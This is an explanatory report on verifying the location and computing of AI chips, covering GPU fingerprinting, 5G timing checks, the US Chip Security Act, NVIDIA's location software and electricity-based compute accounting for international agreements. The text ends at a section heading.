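Reading a key with laboratory instruments probably requires a state or a very well-funded company, and the attacker has to repeat the work for every chip. A software flaw could let much weaker adversaries obtain the keys of a whole product line as soon as someone discovers it. A Verifier can use NVIDIA's online service to check whether a chip's certificate is still valid, but a stolen key can be revoked only after someone notices the theft. The random recalls that Avellar and Grunewald propose would be a better test, because the owner would have to produce the chip itself.

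### Identifying a chip by its manufacturing flaws

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead of a key. No two chips of the same model are exactly alike, because manufacturing leaves small differences that affect how fast their parts work. A program can turn these differences into a fingerprint, which a thief can't read out of memory because the chip doesn't store it.

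The program makes threads on a GPU race to update a shared counter. A GPU has many similar processing blocks (132 in an NVIDIA H200), and each block runs many threads, or sequences of instructions that proceed side by side. One thread in each block reads the counter and increases it by one. Only one thread can do this at a time, so the number a thread reads shows its place in the order. This order differs from chip to chip. The program repeats the race over many rounds and joins all the numbers into one list, which is the fingerprint.

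If each chip had only one fingerprint, its owner could record the answer to the first challenge and have a decoy repeat it in reply to every later one. The program therefore produces a different fingerprint for each seed, a number that determines which thread in each block takes part in each round and how long it waits before racing. Before the chip goes on sale, the manufacturer runs the program with a set of random seeds and records the results. To check the chip, the landmark sends one of these seeds that it hasn't used before and compares the reply with the record.

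There must be too many possible seeds for the owner to try them all in advance. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so one chip could prepare about 11 million answers in a year, and a range of many billions would be safe. The manufacturer also has to run seeds in advance, because the Verifier can check only seeds that the manufacturer has recorded. Daily checks for five years would need about 1,800 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the test described below, registering each chip would take nearly 12 hours. If the list of seeds leaked, the owner could prepare all the answers in about an hour and a half.

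Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 chips from a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the register and tried to match the other two to it. The closest fingerprint in the register belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, this rose to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

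This is a good result for a first attempt, but a Verifier would face a harder task. With only 24 chips, few are likely to have similar fingerprints. The test also always chose the closest match from the register, whereas a landmark has to determine whether a reply came from one named chip or from an impostor that isn't in the register. That requires a cut-off for how closely fingerprints must match, and some genuine chips would fail it because runs on the same chip occasionally differed widely.

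Tee and Happel also leave open whether the fingerprint survives ageing, transport and changes in temperature. Alpay and Alpay report some encouraging evidence for a different fingerprint, a map of how long each part of a GPU takes to reach memory. They kept an NVIDIA RTX 5090 at full load for six hours, and all 358 snapshots of the map stayed almost identical to the first, with correlations above 0.9997. However, chips stay in service for years. They also told chips apart with complete accuracy, but the chips came from two different products, which are easier to distinguish than two chips of the same model.

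### Why a 2.9-second run is too slow

The bigger problem is that the measured delay includes the 2.9 seconds the chip takes to compute the fingerprint, because the landmark's clock runs from the challenge to the reply. If the run time varies by 1%, the delay changes by 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel about 2,900 kilometres through fibre and back. The Verifier could no longer distinguish a chip in Tokyo from one in Shanghai. To limit the error to 100 kilometres, the Verifier would have to know the run time to within about 0.03%.

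An owner might also speed the program up, for example by running the chip above its rated speed, as Tee and Happel warn. The program takes about 2.9 seconds to run, so a 7% gain would save about 200 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel through fibre to anywhere on Earth and back. The researchers don't report the run time more precisely than that, so their test shows that the program can identify a chip, but not that it can locate one.

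The Verifier can't solve this by timing a short signed message and asking for the fingerprint separately, because a decoy with a copied key could answer the timed message while the real chip sent its untimed fingerprint from abroad. Alpay and Alpay's scheme has this gap. They argue that the fingerprint defeats relays, but in their location test the landmarks timed connections to a network port on the GPU's server, and the fingerprint came from a separate program. Recording both results in one certificate doesn't prove that they came from the same place.

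A shorter program would reduce the problem. If a run took 29 milliseconds, a 1% variation would hide only about 29 kilometres. But there would be time for fewer rounds, and the fingerprint would probably be less reliable. The defence also fails if the owner can simulate the chip quickly enough to answer in its place. Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error, since the inner workings of GPUs are proprietary, so they have no theoretical argument that simulation is impossible. They suggest keeping many different fingerprint programs in reserve, so an attacker who has broken the known ones can't be sure of passing the next challenge.

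### A radio inside the chip package

5G CATS, a design from Texas A&M University by Rajaraman and colleagues, has the opposite strengths. It keeps the secret key and is meant to reduce the timing slack. The GPU's sealed package would also hold a small 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and a switch that can stop the chip from computing. The radio would bypass the server, one of the main sources of timing variation, and communicate with a base station at the data centre. The base station serves as the landmark. A licensed network operator runs it, and a fibre connects it to the Verifier.

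The Verifier first measures many honest replies and sets a threshold that 99.9% of them meet. The longest relay that an attacker could hide is then approximately

hideable distance = fibre speed × timing slack ÷ 2.

In the simulation, the fastest honest reply took 3.11 milliseconds and the threshold was 5.72, leaving a slack of 2.60 milliseconds after rounding. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, that allows 260 kilometres each way. The slack depends only on variation between replies, so when the researchers added 1,000 kilometres of fibre between the Verifier and the network, every reply took about 10 milliseconds longer but the slack barely changed, at 2.62 milliseconds.

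They then simulated relays of different lengths. The Verifier rejected 27% of replies sent through a 150-kilometre relay, 99% at 250 kilometres and all at 300 kilometres or more. These results fit the formula well. This much slack would be small enough for Tokyo but far too large for Seoul, because Seoul is so close to North Korea.

The formula fits ordinary 5G much less well:

| Simulated result | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
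|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Slowest accepted reply | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Timing slack | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Hideable distance by the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Replies rejected with a 1,000 km relay | 0.4% | 100% |
| Shortest relay with every reply rejected | 2,000 km | 300 km |

For ordinary 5G, the formula gives 3,928 kilometres, nearly twice the distance at which the Verifier caught every relayed reply. One reason is that this figure depends on the two fastest replies out of 20,000, and an attacker can't count on replies that fast. The other is that the delay a relay adds depends on the phone network's scheduling. The network schedules when each device may transmit, and in this simulation a device could do so only once every 10 milliseconds. A slightly late reply often went out in the same slot as a punctual one, so the relay added no delay,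 but a reply that missed its slot had to wait for the next. Relays of up to 1,000 kilometres were therefore almost undetectable, while at 2,000 kilometres the typical reply took 21.7 milliseconds longer, slightly more than the fibre alone would add. An attacker's practical range on ordinary 5G is between these two distances. At 1,500 kilometres, the Verifier rejected about half of the replies.

5G CATS uses a low-latency form of 5G that allows a transmission every 1.25 milliseconds. The distance that can be hidden depends heavily on how the network operator sets up the network. It rises from 260 to 973 kilometres if time slots last one millisecond instead of a quarter of a millisecond.

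### From erased keys to short leases

Some of the same researchers had earlier designed PowerCATS, which sends the timed messages over the power line instead of by radio. A chip cannot run without power, but power lines are noisy. Rajaraman and colleagues compared how far a Verifier could be from the chip and still detect an attacker 3,000 kilometres away. The limit was 291 to 619 kilometres for PowerCATS and 1,410 for 5G CATS. The comparison is rough, because the PowerCATS delays come from a formula that leaves out queues, while the 5G CATS result comes from a simulation.

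PowerCATS also erases the chip's key after a failed check, so the chip can't start again. This is harsh when the threshold fails one honest reply in a thousand. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied a permanent lock to their simulated 5G CATS replies, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks.

The proposal replaces erasure with execution leases. Each time a chip passes a check, the Verifier sends it a signed permission to compute for a short period. If the chip fails the next check, it stops when the lease runs out and resumes after it passes again. A chip that never answers also stops. This is a considerable advantage over the ordinary landmark scheme, under which an owner can keep a smuggled chip offline and use it indefinitely.

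A chip that replies through a relay and fails only some checks could still compute much of the time. The Verifier therefore counts failures and flags any chip that fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. On the simulated replies, this rule flagged all 20 chips behind a 100-kilometre relay, after a median of 374 checks, and 14 of 20 behind a 50-kilometre relay. It flagged none of the 20 honest chips. Repeated checks can therefore expose relays much shorter than 260 kilometres. The design does not specify how long a lease should last or what should happen to a flagged chip.

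### What exists only on paper

No one has built a 5G CATS chip. The timing results come from a simulation of one chip 300 metres from the base station, with a clear line of sight and no other traffic. A real site might have thousands of chips behind metal racks. Rajaraman and colleagues say their numbers could be too high or too low for a real network. The simulator lacked two features that should make replies faster, but its idealised radio conditions probably made replies look faster than they would be. The researchers tested the leases only by applying the rules to recorded simulation results.

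An attacker could set up a fake base station abroad and give it the identity of an approved one. To detect this, the chip would include that identity in its reply, and the Verifier would compare it with the network operator's own records of where the chip is connected. To pass, the attacker would have to send the traffic through the real base station, which would make this a relay attack. The defence requires the Verifier to trust the operator, and it was specified but not simulated.

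Setting the threshold is another open problem. A Prover can't gain by delaying its replies during an ordinary check, but if the owner can slow them while the Verifier is measuring the normal delay, the threshold will be too high from then on. Five extra milliseconds would leave room for another 500 kilometres of relay.

The design also assumes that nobody can break into the chip package. If someone extracted the key, a decoy beside the approved base station could pass every check, although the smuggled chip would still need valid leases to run. Rajaraman and colleagues see hardware fingerprints as a complement to their scheme, but with the current fingerprint program, a variation of only 0.1% in run time would add 2.9 milliseconds, more than doubling the slack the radio was meant to reduce.

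## The Chip Security Act: location checks for exported chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require advanced AI chips sold abroad to have some mechanism for checking that nobody has diverted them to a forbidden country. That is much less than requiring a sealed radio in every chip. One option is to time a chip's replies. The bill is probably the closest that physical evidence about AI chips has come to being written into law. As of early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence act but had not yet published the final text.

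### Evidence of smuggling

Transformer lists several cases from press investigations and prosecutions. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold NVIDIA's H100 chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips that went on to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The Financial Times found that over three months, NVIDIA chips worth $1 billion secretly reached China through South-East Asian ports.

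According to Grunewald, smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000. Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* mentions a larger case, still only alleged, in which $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips went to China through the server maker Supermicro, with fake servers as cover.

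NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion indisputable but says nobody knows its exact volume. The dispute is therefore now about whether location checks would do much to stop it.

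### What the March 2026 version requires

Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the House bill in March 2026. Rehman, a self-described non-expert, quotes its main clauses in a critical blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

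Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has been illegally diverted. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and Commerce decides which kinds count. The options include periodic audits at the approved site, location checks by ping and company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These attestations are assurances from a company, not signed replies from a chip.

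Commerce could therefore carry out the law without any physical measurement. If it accepted company assurances alone, it would be trusting the firms it is supposed to check. The clause also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible on the day of enactment, which makes it easier for a reluctant department to do less.

The reporting rule is stricter, requiring someone to inform the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that enforces export controls, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a forbidden country. This suits one-sided evidence, because a slow reply or silence would lead to a report after the owner had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

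The committee's version gives Commerce more time than the original did:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Set up the reporting rule | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Require the stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Commerce must | Commerce may, within 2 years of the assessment |

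If the Act became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030. Rehman considers this far too slow and suspects that industry pressure caused the change. Commerce could move faster than the deadlines require.

Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can bring chips back for the visit or hide what shouldn't be there, which is why nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits. The wording allows Commerce to order surprise audits but doesn't require them. Another clause allows, but doesn't require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Without that record, a Verifier has no good way to notice that a chip has stopped responding.

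### Status in Congress

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other chip measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips in the class of Blackwell, the most advanced NVIDIA generation in that debate. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips.

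Support grew in November. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates attributed the measures' better chances of passing to news reports linking Huang to a suspected Chinese agent. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include all three measures. According to Faisal, this was the last approval they needed.

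The same day, Senate leaders took a first procedural step towards a package that would combine the defence bill with emergency government funding, as current funding runs out on 11 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, describe unresolved disputes over military spending and Iran, so the chip provisions could still stall for reasons unrelated to chips. The provisions could also change. In 2025, NVIDIA lobbied with White House support to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. Until the final text is out, nobody outside the talks can be sure that the March options and deadlines have survived.

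### NVIDIA's location software

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to monitor their chips across data centres. Its data could indicate which country a chip is in. NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

At first, customers could choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* then relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced a broader compliance programme that will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes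 the company's aim as helping with "possible smuggling and diversion". The tool remains optional for other customers.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines data from the server with communication delays and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a large deployment for this field, where most results come from a few dozen chips or a simulation, though one very large data centre holds about as many chips. NVIDIA has given no start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

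A requirement on neoclouds could expose a provider that secretly resells part of its stock, because some of its chips would stop reporting. It would be less effective against a shell company that buys through a distributor and never installs the software. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in what it finds, since it would be looking for diversion of chips it sells.

### CSET's assessment

CSET's researchers, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, judged the available methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They concluded that a centrally run system of pings would be best, with physical inspections to follow up on leads. They rated pings as more robust than inventory software, video inspections, mail-in inspections and other ways of locating a chip. Mail-in inspections resemble the random recalls that Avellar and Grunewald propose. Inspections are also feasible, but pings cost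 less and scale better.

The bill's options differ widely on the four criteria. A company's assurance is easy to repeat every month, but an outsider can't verify it. An inspector who sees a chip and checks that it is genuine knows exactly where it is, but only on that day. A ping can check the same chip daily, but it locates the chip only roughly and depends on the chip's key remaining secret. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but of little use near a restricted country's border.

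CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, so that industry can develop and test several. BIS could then mandate the ones that work. CSET also recommends that a single body know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks. NVIDIA's programme doesn't fit this recommendation well if NVIDIA operates the system itself.

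CSET cautiously favours location checks. It expects them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. It also warns that significant shortcomings limit the checks' effectiveness and net value, and that policymakers have given these shortcomings too little attention. That warning is reasonable, given the known attacks and smugglers' ability to keep chips offline.

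### What it would cost

IAPS estimates, as Transformer reports, that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that the system could be ready in as little as six months. The system would also need 100 to 500 new landmark servers near the world's major data centres, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure is just over 1% of the $1 billion in chips that the Financial Times traced to China in a single quarter. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud, so BIS might not need to buy dedicated machines.

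These figures cover only the measurements, not the inspectors, the investigators or the time honest owners would spend explaining failed checks. Those probably account for much of what CSET calls "non-trivial".

If the system covered a million exported chips, about 4,500 would fail their checks each year through breakdowns alone, at the 0.45% yearly replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite. A smuggler could hide a handful of diverted chips among these failures, but not 10,000, especially if a single buyer had ordered them all. Sorting cases by size would be useful because BIS has few staff and large shipments matter most for training large models.

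Supporters mainly argue that a failed check is useful even if it doesn't locate the missing chips. BIS would know which buyer to investigate, perhaps before the shell company has dissolved, and NVIDIA would have a reason to refuse that buyer's next order. Smugglers would then have to set up new companies more often, keep chips offline or pay for technical attacks. This would raise the price of smuggled chips, but a buyer who badly wants them may still pay.

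### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when the subject came up in private technical discussions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

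A sponsor's memory of unrecorded conversations is fairly weak evidence, but NVIDIA's own deployment is much stronger. The company uses communication delays to help check the locations of over 100,000 chips, so it can hardly regard the basic measurement as infeasible. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 also agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and largely built into NVIDIA's chips. Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that current processors already contain the necessary key.

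The word "untested" is fairer if it means untested against determined smugglers. In an earlier letter, from July 2025, SIA and other trade bodies warned that the rules could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". The better objection is that the rules might not achieve their goals, and CSET partly shares that concern. But it is a stronger argument for a trial period with adversarial testing, which CSET's flexible start would allow, than for waiting for a full review before passing any law.

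### Privacy, backdoors and foreign customers

Foreign customers may fear that chips that report to the US government could also spy on them or shut down on command. Foster's first plan gave them some reason for this fear, because it would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. Chinese authorities questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips in 2025, and NVIDIA replied that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors.

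Delay checks reveal a chip's rough location, but not its address or anything about the data on it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a draft of the bill excluded consumer hardware and barred features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. This may not reassure everyone, since it leaves room for disabling a chip with due process. A government worried about surveillance has more reason to object to Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data from the server, and to Commerce's optional record, which would list every chip's user, than to delay checks.

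Beijing made a broader objection in July 2026, when it denounced the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Supporters can answer that location checks do not themselves ban any sale and might make it easier to allow exports to countries that smugglers now use, though this answer is weaker when the same package contains a ban.

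Buyers might also turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In late 2025, Transformer judged Huawei to be far behind in quality and scale, which would limit how many buyers could switch. The risk will grow if that gap narrows.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment raised a different concern at the time, that location checks make sense only if Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips, and it might soon stop wanting to. That concern is much weaker now that Congress is close to banning Blackwell sales. A ban would also make smuggling more profitable and give Chinese companies more reason to rent chips abroad. The AI Overwatch Act contains language against such rentals, but location checks can't help enforce it.

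## Metering electricity to account for a data centre's computing

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not what the chip is doing or whether the building also holds unregistered chips. An electricity meter can help with both. Every working chip draws power, so a site that uses much more electricity than its declared chips need may have undeclared chips. With further assumptions, a Verifier can also estimate how much computing the site did. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five would monitor electricity use to find hidden data centres, and four would use external devices to check the chips at declared ones.

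### Counting chips by the power they draw

An NVIDIA H100 draws about 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. A hundred thousand of them draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and a site that size needs special infrastructure such as large transmission lines.

In the simplest form of power accounting, the Verifier multiplies the number of declared chips by the power each should need and compares the result with the meter:

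expected power = *N* × *g*

Here *N* is the number of declared chips and *g* is the site's power per chip, including each chip's share of the servers, network and cooling. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips, so *g* is about 1.8 kilowatts. If the declared chips accounted for 150 megawatts and the meter read 159, the extra 9 megawatts could be powering 5,000 undeclared chips.

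*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists places where undeclared chips might be hidden at a declared data centre: among the declared chips, in areas that supposedly contain no chips, or in secret rooms. An inspector could miss them, but a meter on the whole building would still record the power they use.

However, *g* depends on how the operator runs the chips. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that 150 megawatts could support 74,000 GB200s at their full 1,200 watts, or 86,000 limited to 960 watts. The 86,000 slower chips would do about 11% more computing in total. A Prover could therefore declare 74,000 chips at full power, run 86,000 at reduced power and draw the same electricity. The 12,000 undeclared chips would be enough for large-scale work. To rule this out, the Verifier would have to check the power settings or count the chips.

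A reading of zero is much easier to interpret. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips without power can't take part in a training run, and that inspectors could confirm a shutdown if they measured the site's power draw and knew about its backup generators. They suggest shutdowns for emergencies or transitional periods, because a shutdown also stops all permitted work.

### Accounting for chip-hours

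If the chips stay on, the Verifier needs to know what they did. In compute accounting, the Verifier estimates how much computing took place and checks how much of it is accounted for by the declared work. The Prover keeps a register of the jobs its chips ran, and the Verifier confirms the entries, for example by re-running small parts of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The Prover passes if the computing left unaccounted for is too little for a violation.

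Take the earlier example of a 100,000-chip site where 5% of the computing is unexplained. Over 90 days, that is 5% of 216 million chip-hours, or 10.8 million. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak in a common training format, those chip-hours amount to

10.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A Verifier who had explained 95% of the site's computing couldn't rule out a secret training run above that threshold. To do so, the Verifier would have to get the unexplained share below about 3.2%, or below 0.8% if the Prover could spread the run over a year. Random meter errors tend to cancel out over such periods, but a deliberate gap doesn't.

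The result also depends on which operations the Verifier counts. During training, a chip calculates many intermediate results that it needs again later to compute the changes to the weights. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the software often discards some and recalculates them. Model operations include each necessary calculation once, while hardware operations also include the repeats. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 10²⁵ model operations but uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ hardware operations. A Prover could claim that the difference was recomputation when it was hidden training.

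Engineers measure utilisation by counting either model operations or hardware operations. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is model operations as a share of the operations the chip could perform at its theoretical peak speed. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is the same share for hardware operations, so it is never lower than MFU. Baker and colleagues use these quantities in three methods of compute accounting, which differ in what the Verifier has to measure.

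### Assuming that the declared work ran efficiently

The method that asks least of the meters uses them only to count chip-hours. A meter on the power supply of each server shows when its chips were active. The Verifier then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = *D* ÷ (*R* × *U*)

*D* is the number of model operations in the declared work, *R* is the chip's theoretical peak in operations per hour, and *U* is the highest MFU the Verifier thinks the Prover could have reached.

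Suppose the Prover declares a training run of 10²⁶ model operations on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly reach an MFU of around 50% in training, so the Verifier sets *U* at 0.5. The Verifier then attributes about 55.6 million chip-hours to the run. If the Prover's software reached only 40%, the run took 69.4 million, and an honest Prover can't account for 13.9 million of them. If the Prover secretly reached 60%, the run took only 46.3 million, which leaves 9.3 million for hidden work. At the same efficiency, those chip-hours allow 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU threshold.

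Utilisation varies so widely that the Verifier is likely to guess too high or too low. A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, while a chip reading a long prompt can keep its arithmetic units busier. *From Chips to Grids* (Nowicka, 2026) puts typical utilisation at 30–40% in clusters with many customers. If the Verifier assumed an MFU of 50% and an honest operator reached 35%, the declared work would explain only 70% of the chip-hours.

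Baker and colleagues propose basing *U* on what similar clusters achieve, or on a theoretical model of the work, instead of on a large overestimate. The Verifier could also help the Prover reach the assumed efficiency, but that would mean giving technology to a possible rival. To detect secret efficiency gains, they suggest also monitoring the chips' power patterns, which a new algorithm might change. They present these as proposals and do not test them against a Prover who is trying to cheat.

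The chip's maker could also collude with the Prover and understate the peak speed *R*. To check *R*, the Verifier could compare the chip with known ones or, for more precision, remove its layers one by one and scan the circuits.

### Estimating operations from energy

A Verifier who doesn't want to assume efficient use can try to calculate the number of operations from the electricity the chips consumed:

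*O* = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *e*(*M*(*t*)) d*t*

*O* is the number of hardware operations performed during the period. *P*(*t*) is the power at time *t* in watts, or joules per second, and *e* is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. *M*(*t*) stands for the measured conditions that affect *e*, such as temperature, cooling and wear. The integral multiplies the energy used in each moment by the operations per joule at that moment, and adds up the results. For example, a chip that draws 400 watts for an hour uses 1.44 million joules. At 0.5 trillion operations per joule, it performs 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

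The Verifier compares this total with the operations that the declared work accounts for, *D* × (HFU ÷ MFU). The most cautious choice is to set HFU ÷ MFU to 1, which gives no credit for recomputation, but then honest training runs that recompute results will fail the check. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the Prover's ratio. A cap of 1 would ban recomputation and make training considerably less efficient. This method is easier to apply to inference, which normally involves no recomputation.

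The quantity *e* is hard to determine. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on an NVIDIA A100 by running matrix multiplication in 60 different ways. One joule was enough for between 0.05 trillion and 1.3 trillion operations, a 25-fold range. The number format made the most difference, a factor of 13.5, because high-precision numbers take more circuitry to multiply. The values of the numbers changed the energy by a factor of almost two, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. Where the chip kept its data changed the energy by only 4%, though the researchers expect a larger effect for work that relies more on memory.

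Clock speed adds to the uncertainty. Raising a chip's clock speed increases its operations per second proportionally but its power more steeply. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the clock and estimated that it affected energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Ardestani and colleagues at Meta projected that lowering a GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would cut its power by 16.7% but reduce its performance by only 5%, so the chip would do about 14% more work per joule. Temperature matters less, at least in a well-cooled building. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

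Baker and colleagues think the Verifier might be able to estimate the number of operations with small error bars for a given type of work, but might be left with several possible counts, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was doing inference. The Prover would then have to show the results of one of these possible workloads, but it could still hide work. Suppose server 1 can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B in the time available, and server 2 can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The Prover assigns each server the job it does best and completes 200 operations of each job, but declares the opposite assignment and only 100 of each, which hides half the work. The Verifier could refuse to accept such inefficient assignments.

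### What a perfect meter leaves open

Kimpson and colleagues used these measurements to calculate the worst case of 1.16 mentioned earlier. They gave the Verifier a perfect meter, and assumed that the declared work really ran in the declared number format. The hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity, can then be no larger than the smaller of these two quantities:

- energy: *h* × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) ÷ *c* + Δ*P* ÷ (*c* × *F*)
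- capacity: (1 − *h*) × *γ*

The declared work uses a share *h* of the machine's capacity. Each declared operation takes between *r*ₘᵢₙ and *r*ₘₐₓ joules, and each hidden operation takes at least *c* joules. Δ*P* is the uncertainty in the power the machine draws for anything other than computing. *F* is the machine's peak speed in the declared format, and *γ* is how many times faster it runs in the hidden work's format.

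The energy limit depends mainly on how much the Prover can overstate the energy that declared work needs, which is up to *r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ per operation. Declaring more work lets the Prover hide more energy use, but it also leaves less machine time for undeclared work, so the machine's capacity sets the other limit.

For declared work in a 16-bit format, the A100 measurements give *r*ₘₐₓ = 2.19, *r*ₘᵢₙ = 1.10 and *c* = 0.51 trillionths of a joule, with Δ*P* = 41.2 watts. The published peak *F* is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and *γ* is 2 because hidden work in an 8-bit format can run twice as fast. At *h* = 0.42, both limits are about 1.16, but a Prover could hide that much only if a single program achieved all the most favourable values at once.

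To see how much of this a real program could use, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that consumed the same total energy. The honest job did its declared work on numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply. The cheating job did the same amount of declared work on numbers that take less energy, and used the energy saved for 8-bit operations. It hid up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is far too high for the 5% example.

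Re-running the declared work on the Verifier's own chips would show how much energy it needs, and could reduce the limit from 1.16 to 0.34. But this works only if the Verifier knows the Prover's clock speed. Otherwise the limit stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the chip could send a signed report of its clock speed, the site could lock the speed, or an antenna could detect it from the chip's radio emissions, but they say that nobody can deploy any of these methods today.

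The limit falls to 0.071 if the hidden work must resemble the parts of a real language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured, because multiplying useful numbers takes more energy than multiplying zeros. It falls to its lowest value, 0.059, if the Verifier can also assume that the chip was never idle and cold. If that limit held for each of 100,000 A100s over 90 days, it would still allow 1.4 × 10²⁵ hidden operations. Most would be in an 8-bit format that Kimpson and colleagues consider unsuitable for training a frontier model from scratch, which makes the total less alarming. The total is also rough, because they have no formula for a whole site. They tested only A100s and read the energy from the chip's own counter, which a real Verifier couldn't trust.

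### Matching power patterns to declared work

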